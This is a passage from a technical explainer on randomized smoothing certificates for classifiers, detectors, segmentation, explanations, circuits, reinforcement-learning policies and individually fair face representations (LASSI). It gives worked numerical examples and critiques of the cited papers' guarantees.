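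This shortcut does not work with uniform noise. Suppose the same random number is added to both coordinates of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4). Whatever the number is, the coordinates of the first point still differ by 0.6 and those of the second by 0.2. A classifier that checks whether the difference exceeds 0.4 can therefore always tell the points apart, although their L1 distance is only 0.4.

The next table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The Laplace figures come from Yang's group and the others from Levine and Feizi, with the better of two training methods at each radius.

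| Noise | L1 radius 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| Uniform | 60 | 47 | 27 |
| Random rounding, exact count | 63 | 51 | 36 |

At the highest noise level, the exact method took 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples. An L1 radius of 4 is still a modest guarantee. It covers an attack that changes four of the image's 3,072 colour values from minimum to maximum, or all of them by a third of a brightness step. Levine and Feizi left open whether the method extends to other norms.

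### Hiding features at random

A different kind of noise protects against an attacker who can change a few features by any amount. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep k randomly chosen features out of N and replace the rest with a symbol that means "no information". The base classifier labels many such copies, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

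Suppose the attacker changes r features. A copy that hides all of them is the same before and after the attack, so its vote cannot change. The chance of such a copy is the number of ways to choose k features from the N − r unchanged ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all N:

h = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k).

In the worst case, the classifier labels every copy that reveals a changed feature as A before the attack and as another class after it. A's share therefore falls by at most 1 − h, so the prediction is safe if p_A − (1 − h) > ½.

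Take N = 50 features, of which the attacker changes r = 3. If each copy keeps k = 10 features,

h = (40 × 39 × 38) / (50 × 49 × 48) = 0.504.

The top class then needs more than 99.6% of the votes. If each copy keeps only 5 features, h rises to 0.724 and the top class needs more than 77.6%, but the base classifier has to classify the input from a tenth of its features instead of a fifth.

The best k balances these two effects. The table below shows the results on MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. The last column gives the number of changed pixels that the certificate covers for at least half of the test images.

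| Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3% | none |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |

The best median certificate was 7 pixels on CIFAR-10, with 78% accuracy compared with 93% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet it was 16 pixels, with 61% accuracy compared with 76%. The models seem more robust than their certificates guarantee. On MNIST, a trial-and-error attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to make the 45-pixel model fail or abstain, though a better attack might need fewer.

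The "no information" symbol is important because it lets the base classifier tell which pixels are genuine. A method that Guang-He Lee and others published in the same year gives the hidden pixels random values instead. Its median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and one colour value of one pixel on ImageNet. Later methods hide words or randomly add and delete graph edges on similar principles.

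### Patches

A sticker changes many pixels, but they are all next to each other. If each copy of a CIFAR-10 image keeps 75 scattered pixels out of 1,024, it hides an entire 5-by-5 patch only about 15% of the time, which is far too rarely for a certificate.

The block version of ablation keeps a connected piece of the image instead. In an image 32 columns wide, there are 32 ways to keep a band of four neighbouring columns, if bands may wrap around the edge. The patch touches only 8 of these bands, wherever it is. Each of those 8 votes could switch from A to the runner-up, and each switch would reduce A's lead by 2, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. The program can run on all 32 bands, so this certificate is also exact. Levine and Feizi's 2020 patch defence uses this principle of limiting how many votes a patch can affect.

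### Brightness, rotation and other transformations

Brightening an image adds the same number b to every pixel value. On a CIFAR-10 image, brightening by b = 0.1 is a change with an L2 norm of 5.5, which is larger than the usual Gaussian certificates cover. But brightening has only one parameter, so smoothing can add noise to that parameter instead of to the pixels. For each noisy copy, it draws one Gaussian number ε and adds it to every pixel value.

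Brightening an image by b and then by ε is the same as brightening it by b + ε. The attack therefore only shifts the distribution of the brightness parameter, and the radius theorem applies in one dimension. The prediction stays the same for every b with |b| < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.2 and p_A = 0.99, brightness can change by up to 0.47, almost half the range from black to white. The guarantee doesn't cover any other change, even to a single pixel. It also fails if the software clips values above white or below black between the two steps, because the combined change is then no longer always b + ε.

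Rotation also has one parameter, but rotating a digital image twice does not give exactly the same result as rotating it once by the total angle. After a turn of 10 degrees, most pixels fall between the points of the grid, so the software interpolates by averaging neighbouring pixels. A further turn of 5 degrees interpolates again and blurs the image more than a single turn of 15 degrees would. The noisy copies of a rotated image therefore differ from copies made by rotating the original once by the combined angle, and the theorem does not apply directly.

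Marc Fischer, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev dealt with this in 2020 by treating the interpolation error as a second, small perturbation, bounding its L2 size and adding Gaussian pixel noise to cover it. TSS, a 2021 method by Linyi Li and others, instead rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and computes an ordinary L2 certificate at each. It also calculates how much the image can change between neighbouring angles. If, for example, every image in between lies within 0.1 of one of these rotated images, and all the rotated images have the same predicted class and a certified radius above 0.1, the guarantee covers the whole range of angles. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* lists later extensions to three-dimensional data, image deformations and parameters that multiply rather than add.

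### The L-infinity barrier

Many attacks in the research literature change every pixel value by a small amount, typically up to 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The L2 guarantee from Gaussian smoothing can be converted into a guarantee against these attacks. If each of d values changes by at most t, the L2 size of the change is at most t√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of R/√d.

| Image | Values d | L∞ radius guaranteed by an L2 radius of 1 |
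|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 4.6/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 in colour | 150,528 | 0.66/255 |

The second guarantee is less than one brightness step, so by itself it doesn't rule out any L∞ attack on an ordinary digital image. Certifying an L∞ radius of 8/255 at this image size would require an L2 radius of 12.2. Even with 100,000 unanimous votes, reaching that radius would require noise with a standard deviation of σ = 3.2, more than three times the difference between black and white.

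Cohen and colleagues had hoped that another noise distribution would protect against L∞ changes as well as Gaussian noise protects against L2 changes. Three papers from early 2020 showed that no distribution can if the certificate uses only vote shares.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the simplest argument, which uses a classifier that adds up all the pixel values and compares the sum with a threshold. Independent noise at σ = 1 partly cancels out, so on an ImageNet picture the sum has a standard deviation of only √d = 388. Raising every value by 2/255 moves the sum by 1,181, about three standard deviations. If the threshold lies halfway, the classifier returns A for 94% of the noisy copies of the original picture and 6% of the noisy copies of the brighter one. A vote of 94% therefore cannot certify robustness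 to a change of 2/255 in every value at this noise level.

The same classifier works against any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent in each coordinate, because the standard deviation of the sum grows only with √d. For a two-class vote of 99% to 1%, Kumar and colleagues prove that no such noise can certify an L∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 2.3σ/√d. Uniform noise, the best choice for L1, has a much lower L∞ limit of 3.5σ/d.

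Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ_∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allow noise that is not independent across pixels. They show that, for a fixed L∞ radius and a fixed lead in the vote, the noise on 99% of the pixels must grow at least in proportion to √d. An image with four times as many pixels then needs twice as much noise on nearly all of them, while the range from black to white stays the same. They conclude that converting the L2 radius to an L∞ radius is almost the best that smoothing can do.

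Yang and colleagues also cover noise whose distribution varies with the input. They assume only that the noise leaves distant inputs distinguishable, since otherwise the smoothed classifier would be useless. Their result also rules out L1 and L2 radii that grow with the number of dimensions.

These theorems limit how much robustness anyone can prove from the votes, though a particular smoothed network may be more robust than that. The limit on certificates has persisted in practice, and in April 2026 Lin and colleagues still described the L∞ radii of their fast method as inherently small.

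### Working in fewer dimensions

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) projects the image onto a smaller number of directions that carry most of the variation in the data, then adds noise there. Changes at right angles to those directions have no effect on the prediction, so the certified region extends much further along them. This increases the region's volume but not necessarily its L∞ radius. For example, if the projection preserves overall brightness, it does not shrink a slight brightening of every pixel.

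*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces and proves an L2 radius for the original image. It is unrelated to the similarly named 2025 method that chooses a noise level for each image.

### Measuring more than the vote

The barrier applies to certificates that use only vote shares, so measuring something else about the base classifier could avoid it. Higher-order certificates, which Jeet Mohapatra and others proposed in 2020, also use the slope of the vote share at x. The worst classifier in the original proof is a half-space, which has the steepest possible slope, so a lower measured slope rules it out.

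For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.8, the ordinary radius is 0.42. If the slope is known to be exactly zero, the worst classifier returns A in a strip centred on x that extends 0.64 to either side, and the radius rises to 0.63. The gain is smaller in practice, because the slope also has to be estimated from noisy copies and the certificate must allow for the error. The "full-information" method of Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and others uses many more statistics of the base classifier's output, but according to Yang and colleagues it takes 100 times as long as methods that use only the vote.

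Double sampling, which Linyi Li and others introduced in 2022, takes a second vote under a different noise distribution. As Shu and colleagues explain, the worst classifier must then match both votes. The second distribution can be the first with the longest noise vectors removed. If the base classifier is right on essentially all of the remaining vectors, it can make mistakes only far from x, and a small shift moves few noisy copies that far. In this case, the L2 radius grows at least in proportion to √d, so the L∞ radius no longer shrinks as images get larger.

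This was the first theoretical way around the barrier, but it depends on how errors are distributed around x, and real classifiers often meet the condition only partly. Shu and colleagues tested other noise distributions for double sampling and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over the original. In theory, noise with a smaller exponent gives larger radii if the condition holds, but a larger exponent worked better for classifiers that did not meet it well.

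### Using known invariances

Some models are designed to give the same answer when their input is transformed in certain ways. A classifier for point clouds, which are sets of points measured on an object's surface, may ignore the object's position and orientation. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* shows how to use these invariances in certification. Shifting, rotating or reordering the points before adding Gaussian noise gives the same distribution as doing so afterwards, so the smoothed classifier inherits these invariances from the base classifier. If one of these transformations moves an altered input into the certified ball around x, the smoothed classifier must give that input the same prediction as x.

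For a classifier that ignores position, this means subtracting the average movement of the points before measuring the change. Suppose an attacker moves all 100 points of an object 0.2 to the right and one of them another 0.5 up. The total L2 change is 2.06, but only 0.50 remains after subtracting the average, so a certified radius of 0.6 is enough. For rotations, the method finds the rotation that brings the altered object closest to the original, then measures the remaining distance.

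A stronger certificate comes from searching for the worst classifier only among those with the same invariance. It can give much larger guarantees in some cases, but in practical experiments the simpler method came close, especially at low noise. Both certificates require the invariance to hold exactly, so they don't apply to a network that has only learned from rotated examples to give similar answers.

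## How does smoothing work when the output is not a single label?

Many models return something other than a single label, such as a price, the corners of a box around a face, or a class for every pixel in a street scene. Two noisy copies of an input rarely give exactly the same output, so there is no majority output to pick.

The radius theorem still helps, because its proof works for any yes-or-no property of the output. If a share p of the noisy copies of x has the property, then after a shift of length r the share lies between

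Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

The property can be "the output is at most 5" or "the output lies inside this ball".

### Numbers: the median instead of the mean

Averaging the outputs over the noisy copies can replace the vote, but the guarantee is weak. Suppose a detector returns the horizontal position of a box's edge in an image 640 pixels wide. Under noise, its outputs follow a bell curve around 320 with a standard deviation of 2 pixels. For a shift of length σ, the certificate guarantees only that the average stays between 102 and 538. The range is this wide because the certificate uses only the average and the limits 0 and 640, so it must also hold for a detector that returns 0 half of the time and 640 the other half. If the outputs have no known limits, there is no guarantee, because the model might return an enormous number in a region that very few noisy copies of x reach,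 and the shift could make copies more likely to land there.

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, return the median output instead. For any threshold t, "the output is at most t" is a yes-or-no property, so the formula above limits how much the share of outputs with that property can change. The median at x + δ therefore lies between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) quantiles of the outputs at x. For r = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles, which are 318 and 322 in the example.

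The guarantee therefore depends on how closely the outputs cluster, and a few extreme outputs beyond those percentiles do not affect it. In practice, one sorts the sampled outputs and takes values slightly outside the percentiles as the limits, to allow for sampling error. With 2,000 samples, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.36, the limits are roughly the 100th and 1,900th values.

Chiang and colleagues applied the method to object detectors, which return a list of boxes whose length and order vary between noisy copies of an image. They denoise each copy, group the boxes by label and location, sort each group, and take the median of each coordinate. A box is certified if its label cannot change and every box within the coordinate limits still overlaps the true one by at least half, measured as shared area divided by combined area.

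On MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the YOLOv3 detector had an average precision of 48.7%, a score that falls with missed objects and false detections. Smoothing reduced it to 32.0%, and the certified average precision at a radius of 0.36 was only 4.2%. An attack lowered the share of objects found by just 1.1%, so the detector may be much more robust than its certificate guarantees, although a stronger attack might do more damage.

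Averages can be used if more is known about the outputs. If their standard deviation at x is s, a standard inequality shows that a shift of length r moves the average by at most s·√(exp(r²/σ²) − 1), which is about 1.3s when r = σ. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) returns to averages and uses measured statistics of this kind. But a sample cannot give a reliable upper limit on s if the outputs are unbounded.

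Neither the average nor the median suits a model whose predictions fall into distinct groups, such as predictions that a pedestrian will step left or right. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) divides the possible outputs into regions and smooths separately within each one.

### Vectors and images: center smoothing

A median requires outputs that can be ordered from low to high, and vectors, boxes and images have no such order. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) requires only a way to measure the distance between two outputs. The smoothed model returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs.

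To see how far this centre can move, let c be the centre at x and c′ be the centre at an altered input x′ at distance r from x.

1. Draw a ball around c that contains more than a share Φ(r/σ) of the outputs at x, and call its radius ρ. By the formula above, this ball still contains more than half of the outputs at x′.
2. The smallest ball around c′ contains at least half of the outputs at x′. Together the two balls contain more than 100% of these outputs, so they must share some point y.
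3. The ball around c′ has a radius of at most ρ, since it is the smallest ball with half of the outputs and the ball around c already contains that many.
4. The distance from c to y is at most ρ, and so is the distance from y to c′. The centre has therefore moved by at most 2ρ.

The ball around c has to contain 84.1% of the outputs at x for r = σ and 97.7% for r = 2σ.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, and the shares have to come from samples. The practical procedure is:

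1. Run the model on n noisy copies of x. Choose as the centre the output with the smallest median distance to the others, and draw the ball around it that contains half of them.
2. Run the model on n fresh copies, and abstain if too few of the outputs fall inside this ball. With the paper's usual settings, the minimum is 46.7%.
3. Run the model on m further copies, and measure how far each output lies from the centre.
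4. Find the distance R̂ that covers a share q of these outputs, where q = Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + r/σ) + √(log(1/α₂)/(2m)).
5. Report that the output can move by at most 3R̂.

The margin Δ, usually 0.05, allows for sampling error in the choice of centre, and the square root allows for error in measuring the distances. For r = σ and a million copies, these two terms raise the required share from 84.1% to 87.1%. The factor is 3 instead of 2 because a ball centred on one of the outputs may need twice the radius of the smallest ball.

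The exact guarantee is that, for an altered input x′ within distance r of x, the outputs returned for x and x′ differ by at most 3R̂ with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). α₁ limits the chance that sampling gives a bad centre for x′, and α₂ limits the chance that R̂ is too small. Kumar and Goldstein set both to 0.005, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 99%. They state the result for all x′ at once, but their proof covers only one x′ at a time, so each altered input an attacker submits brings a new chance, up to α₁, of a bad centre. The model may also abstain on an altered input.

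In a test on a face detector with r = 2σ, the median certified overlap between the boxes for the original and altered versions of 50 photographs was at least 80% for radii up to 0.5. Up to half of the photographs may therefore have a weaker guarantee. The overlap also doesn't measure how well either box matches the true position of the face. The sample of 10,000 copies was barely large enough, since q was already 99.95% and the procedure fails if q exceeds 100%.

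Work on fair representations uses center smoothing to limit how far a person's representation can move. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead averages representations over the noise and bounds the angle between the average and the original.

### Many labels at once: certified segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. Voting on the whole map fails because two noisy copies of the image rarely produce identical maps. Certifying each pixel separately and taking the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel on the edge of an object can reduce that radius to zero.

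Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, fix the radius in advance by choosing a threshold τ of at least one half. They label a pixel only if one class receives more than a fraction τ of that pixel's votes. All labelled pixels then have the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ), and the model abstains on the rest. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

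Fischer and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee when they say that the labels of these pixels stay the same within R. The radius theorem keeps the winning share above one half, not above τ. If a class has 76% of a pixel's vote, a shift of 0.17 could reduce it to 51%. An attacker can't make another class win that pixel, but may be able to make the model abstain.

Testing every pixel separately can produce many false certificates. A street photograph of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels needs about two million tests, so if each had a failure probability of 0.001, about 2,000 pixels could receive false certificates. Applying the Bonferroni correction across all pixels limits the chance of even one false certificate to 0.001. For τ = 0.75, a class then needs 98 of 100 votes instead of 89.

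Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never certifies fewer pixels. It sorts the pixels by p-value, the probability of getting at least that many votes if the true share were only τ. It then compares the smallest p-value with α/N, the next with α/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose three pixels have p-values of 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0009, and α is 0.001. Bonferroni compares each with 0.00033 and certifies only the first pixel. Holm's limits are 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, so it certifies all three.

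On 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, the method correctly labelled and certified 88% of pixels at a radius of 0.17, and abstained on 11%. An ordinary model labelled 97% correctly, without any guarantee. Certification took 93 seconds per image, compared with half a second for one run of the model. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.5 reduced certified accuracy to 34% at full resolution. Certified accuracy was still 82% when the model worked on images shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, because shrinking averages out noise.

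The radius is small for images of this size. An attacker who spread a change of 0.17 evenly over all 6.3 million colour values could alter each by about a fiftieth of a brightness step.

*Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) gives unstable pixels a coarser class, such as "vehicle" instead of "car", where the original method would abstain. The 2021 procedure is still in use. For example, *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) keeps its certification steps but changes the noise.

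### Certified explanations

An attribution method explains a classifier's decision by scoring each pixel's influence on it. Tiny changes to an image can rearrange these scores without changing the predicted class. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* had certified how many of the highest-scoring pixels remain among the highest, but not which ones.

*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies individual pixels by treating the explanation as a segmentation with two classes. A pixel is "important" if its score is in the top K per cent and "unimportant" otherwise. For each pixel, the segmentation procedure then certifies one of these classes or abstains.

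They compared 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, mostly at a radius of 0.10. The best overall results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the prediction changes, and LRP, which traces the output score back through the layers. Most other gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels when applied at the input layer.

A stable explanation can still be useless. Anani and colleagues joined four images of different classes into a grid and measured whether the pixels marked as important for a class fell in that class's quarter. Two gradient methods applied to the last layer had very high certification rates but did no better than chance on this test. They produced nearly the same grid-like pattern for every image, so noise could not change it.

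### Certified Circuits

Interpretability researchers also look for circuits, the small parts of a network that carry out a particular task. A discovery method takes a set of examples, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and selects the components that matter for them. Replacing a few photographs can change the selection.

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) protects the selection against such edits. It deletes each example with probability p, runs the discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It certifies a component as "in" or "out" if more than a fraction τ of the runs agree, and abstains otherwise.

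An edit can affect a run only if the edited example survives the deletion. Deletion removes all r edited examples with probability pʳ, so the winning share falls by at most 1 − pʳ. It stays at or above one half if pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ. With τ = 0.95, this covers one added, removed or replaced example at p = 0.6 and 59 at p = 0.99. As in segmentation, the proof covers only the majority decision. An edit may still turn a certified component into an abstention, so the claim that the certified circuit itself stays unchanged is too strong.

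For image classes in a ResNet-101, the certified circuits kept 34% of the candidate components, compared with 70% for the ordinary method. Run on their own, the certified circuits recognised 95% of their class's images, compared with 83% for the ordinary circuits. On photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits recognised 94%, the ordinary circuits 60% and the full network 7%. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. These percentages therefore do not measure ordinary classification accuracy.

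The image certificates cover only one edit to a set of 50 photographs. The much larger radii come from language tasks with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On those tasks, certified circuits matched the ordinary ones' perfect accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer connections. But each task had 100 example prompts, and deleting each prompt with 99% probability leaves one on average and none in 37% of draws. If a component stays in the circuit after 59 of the 100 prompts are replaced by arbitrary text, the method may select it for almost any text rather than for its role in the task.

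### Sequences of actions

A game-playing agent chooses each action from its latest observation, and an attacker may alter every observation. Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) introduced in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each observation. The original smoothing proof assumes that an attack shifts the Gaussian distribution by a fixed amount, but here the attacker sees how the agent reacted to earlier noise and chooses the next change accordingly. Kumar, Levine and Feizi prove a version of the Neyman-Pearson lemma for this case. In the worst case, an attacker who adapts does no better than one who changes only the first observation, by the full amount allowed. If the agent reaches a given total reward with probability p, under attack it still does so with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ), where B is the total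 L2 size of the changes. For p = 0.95 and B = σ, this is 74%. The guarantee covers the total reward, so individual actions may change. In the video game Pong, the certified score for a single round was higher than the score of an undefended agent under an actual attack, but the certificates did not extend well to a full game.

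## How can a generative model and smoothing prove that similar people are treated alike?

Individual fairness requires that people who count as similar receive the same decision. A proof of this has the same form as a robustness certificate, but a similarity set, which contains everyone who counts as similar to a given person, replaces the perturbation set. The proof shows that the model makes the same decision for everyone in that set.

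Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, defined treating similar people alike using a distance between people, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the task. The classifier may randomise its answers, but its probabilities for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and a bank approves the first with probability 0.7, it must approve the second with probability between 0.6 and 0.8. Dwork and colleagues want this distance to be public and expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to set it. They call its availability one of the most challenging parts of their proposal. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, still describe it as a barrier. They estimate the distance from people's answers to questions such as whether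 person i is more similar to j or to k.

### Regulator, producer and consumer

Fair representation learning turns each person's record into a new list of numbers, called a representation, before anyone uses the data for decisions. The representation should keep useful information and drop whatever would allow unfair treatment. Deleting the column for race or sex is not enough, because other columns reveal it. A lender can still discriminate by neighbourhood, for instance, which is known as redlining.

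McNamara, Ong and Williamson (2017) divide the work among three parties in *Provably Fair Representations*. In their loan example, a government authority (the data regulator) oversees fairness, a credit bureau (the data producer) computes the representations, and a bank (the data user, or data consumer) trains its own model on them.

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (2020) describes a proof divided this way. The producer calculates the greatest distance between a person's representation and that of anyone similar. The consumer then proves that its classifier gives the same answer for every representation within that distance of the person's. Together, these results show that the whole system is fair to that person. The method works on tables, where a regulator can define similarity by rules about the columns. Its proofs rely on solvers that cannot handle large image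 networks.

### Why pixels cannot define similar faces

A photograph has no separate value for skin tone, and pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two people are. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that paler skin raises a third of them by 0.2, which is a change of 12.8 in L2 distance. Repainting the mouth by changing 450 values by 0.6 each is a change of 12.7. A ball around the original image that is large enough to contain the paler face therefore also contains faces with a different mouth, and a smile classifier that gave the same answer throughout the ball would be useless.

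Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) point out in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that some realistic changes, such as opening a person's eyes, have no explicit formula. A generative model can represent such a change as a movement in its latent space, the space of codes from which it has been trained to produce realistic images.

### The similarity set

*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to certify individual fairness for photographs. Its method, LASSI, relies on a generative model called Glow. Glow's encoder E turns an image x into a latent code z = E(x) with 12,288 numbers, and its decoder D turns the code back into exactly the same image. Other common generative models either lack an efficient encoder or reconstruct the image only approximately.

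The next ingredient is an attribute vector a. To obtain one for pale skin, Peychev and colleagues take the average code of all training faces with the label "pale skin" and subtract the average code of all the others. Adding a to a person's code and decoding the result should give the same person with paler skin, and subtracting it should give darker skin. The similarity set is then a line segment in latent space:

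S(x) = { z + t·a : |t| ≤ ε }.

They set ε = 1 after checking by eye that the decoded faces looked realistic. With ε = 1, each half of the segment is as long as the average difference between the two groups. The segment corresponds to a complicated curve in pixel space. For several attributes, the set contains every z + t₁a₁ + t₂a₂ + … where (t₁, t₂, …) has an L2 norm of at most ε. The regulator fixes Glow, the attribute vectors and ε.

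### Training the representation

The producer trains a network R that turns the latent code into a representation of 512 numbers. Training minimises a weighted sum of up to three losses:

- The adversarial loss is the greatest distance between the representation of x and that of any point in its similarity set. Training estimates it from ten random points on the segment.
- The classification loss measures how badly an auxiliary classifier predicts a known label, such as "smiling", from the representation.
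- The reconstruction loss measures how badly another network recovers the latent code from the representation. It is useful if the producer does not know what the consumer will want to predict.

If trained with the adversarial loss alone, R could give everyone the same representation, which would be perfectly fair but useless. On validation images, raising the weight of the adversarial loss from 0.001 to 0.05 increased the share of faces with a fairness certificate from 13% to 98%, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

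The consumer then trains a classifier C on representations with added Gaussian noise.

### The certification chain

Training encourages fairness but proves nothing, so each new photograph x goes through four further steps:

1. Compute the latent code z = E(x).
2. Draw thousands of Gaussian random numbers t, compute R(z + t·a) for each, and apply center smoothing. This gives a central representation r_cs and a distance d_cs. The smoothed representation of anyone in the similarity set lies within d_cs of r_cs.
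3. Run C on many noisy copies of r_cs, and compute the ordinary certified radius d_rs.
4. Certify the input if d_cs < d_rs.

The noise in step 2 has only one dimension, however large the image is. A similar person's code lies on the same line, so a change of skin tone only shifts the distribution of t. Smoothing against changes in brightness works the same way.

In an invented example, latent codes have only two numbers. If the average code is (1.0, 0.4) for pale faces and (0.2, 0.1) for the others, then a = (0.8, 0.3). Anna's code is (0.5, 2.0), so her similarity set runs from (−0.3, 1.7) to (1.3, 2.3). With noise of σ = 0.65 on t and the usual settings, center smoothing finds the distance from r_cs within which about 97% of the sampled representations lie. It then triples this distance, so if the distance is 0.9, d_cs = 2.7.

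The consumer's classifier uses noise of σ = 2.5 and returns "smiling" for 93,000 of 100,000 noisy copies of r_cs. The lower confidence bound on p_A is 0.9275, which gives d_rs = 3.64. This exceeds 2.7, so Anna gets a certificate. If the classifier had returned "smiling" for only 80,000 copies, the prediction would be the same, but d_rs would be 2.07, which is too small for a certificate.

Center smoothing fails with probability at most α_cs = 0.01, and the classifier's certificate fails with probability at most α_rs = 0.001. The chance that either fails is at most 1.1%, so the guarantee holds with probability at least 98.9%. Peychev and colleagues state this guarantee for the whole similarity set at once, but the center smoothing proof covers only one altered input at a time. The 98.9% figure therefore applies to a comparison between Anna and one similar person, and that person's own run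 may also abstain or err.

In most of the experiments, C is a linear classifier with two classes, so the consumer could calculate d_rs directly as the distance to the decision boundary, without sampling and without α_rs.

### Results on CelebA

CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrities, labelled for 40 attributes. Peychev and colleagues tested 312 of them at 64 by 64 pixels, taking up to six seconds per image. They compared LASSI with two other ways to train R: ordinary training, which uses only the classification loss, and data augmentation, which also trains on random faces from each person's similarity set. The table gives accuracy, then certified fairness, which is the share of images with a fairness certificate. Both are percentages averaged over five training runs.

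| Task | Sensitive attribute | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Pale skin | 86.3 / 0.6 | 85.7 / 12.2 | 85.9 / 98.0 |
| Smiling | Young | 86.3 / 38.2 | 85.9 / 43.0 | 86.3 / 98.8 |
| Smiling | Makeup | 86.3 / 0.4 | 85.3 / 13.7 | 85.6 / 91.3 |
| Smiling | Pale skin, young and blond hair | 86.2 / 0.0 | 86.4 / 3.6 | 85.5 / 86.5 |
| Earrings | Pale skin | 81.3 / 24.3 | 81.0 / 40.4 | 85.0 / 98.5 |

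Certified fairness counts wrong predictions as well as correct ones, so it has to be read together with accuracy. A classifier that always answers "no earrings" is perfectly fair by this measure and is right for 78.2% of the test images.

The rise from 0.6% to 98.0% for pale skin is mostly a gain in what one can prove. Peychev and colleagues also checked whether each model gives the same answer for the original face and both ends of the segment. The ordinary model did so for 78.4% of the images and LASSI for 99.6%. The ordinary model was therefore unfair to at least a fifth of the faces, but to far fewer than 99% of them.

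Its certificates failed because d_cs was too large, averaging 33.4 on the validation images. For comparison, the representations of two unrelated people are typically about 32 apart if each of the 512 numbers in a representation has a variance of 1. Even at σ = 10, the noise level that worked best for this model, certifying a radius of 33.4 would require 99.96% of the vote.

The loss of accuracy is small relative to a model that also starts from Glow's latent codes, but larger relative to an ordinary image network. ResNet-18, working directly on the photographs, reached 90.9% accuracy on the smiling task, five percentage points higher than the whole system. At 128 by 128 pixels, LASSI's certified fairness for pale skin was only 70.6%, and it varied widely between training runs.

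The results also depend on how the regulator defines the attribute vector. Another option is the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary of a linear classifier trained to recognise pale skin from latent codes. With this vector, ordinary training achieved 34.0% certified fairness and LASSI achieved 98.8%. A third definition corrects for correlations between the sensitive attribute and the task. Ordinary training achieved 89.0% with it, so a regulator who chose this definition would find the ordinary model mostly fair already.

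### Unknown tasks and FairFace

To test whether a producer can prepare representations without knowing the task, Peychev and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the reconstruction loss. They then trained classifiers for seven tasks. Certified fairness was between 91% and 94% for pale skin and at least 80% for all three attributes together. Accuracy fell more on some tasks. For recognising an open mouth, it was 81.5% with pale skin as the sensitive attribute, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-18.

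FairFace contains 97,698 photographs balanced by race. The task was to predict age, and the attribute vector came from the label "Black". The similarity set was smaller, with ε = 0.5. The transferred model in the table learned its representation mainly by reconstruction, with a small weight on the task with two age groups. The figures are again accuracy and certified fairness in per cent.

| Age groups | Ordinary training | LASSI | Transferred model |
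|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.0 / 5.7 | 72.0 / 95.0 | 74.9 / 91.7 |
| 3 | 67.0 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 90.8 | 67.7 / 88.0 |
| 9 | 42.2 / 0.0 | 41.5 / 65.9 | 37.1 / 77.5 |

With nine age groups, neighbouring groups often get similar scores, so the certified radius is small. LASSI certified about two thirds of the faces on this task, but most of its predictions were wrong.

### Do the certificates apply to real people?

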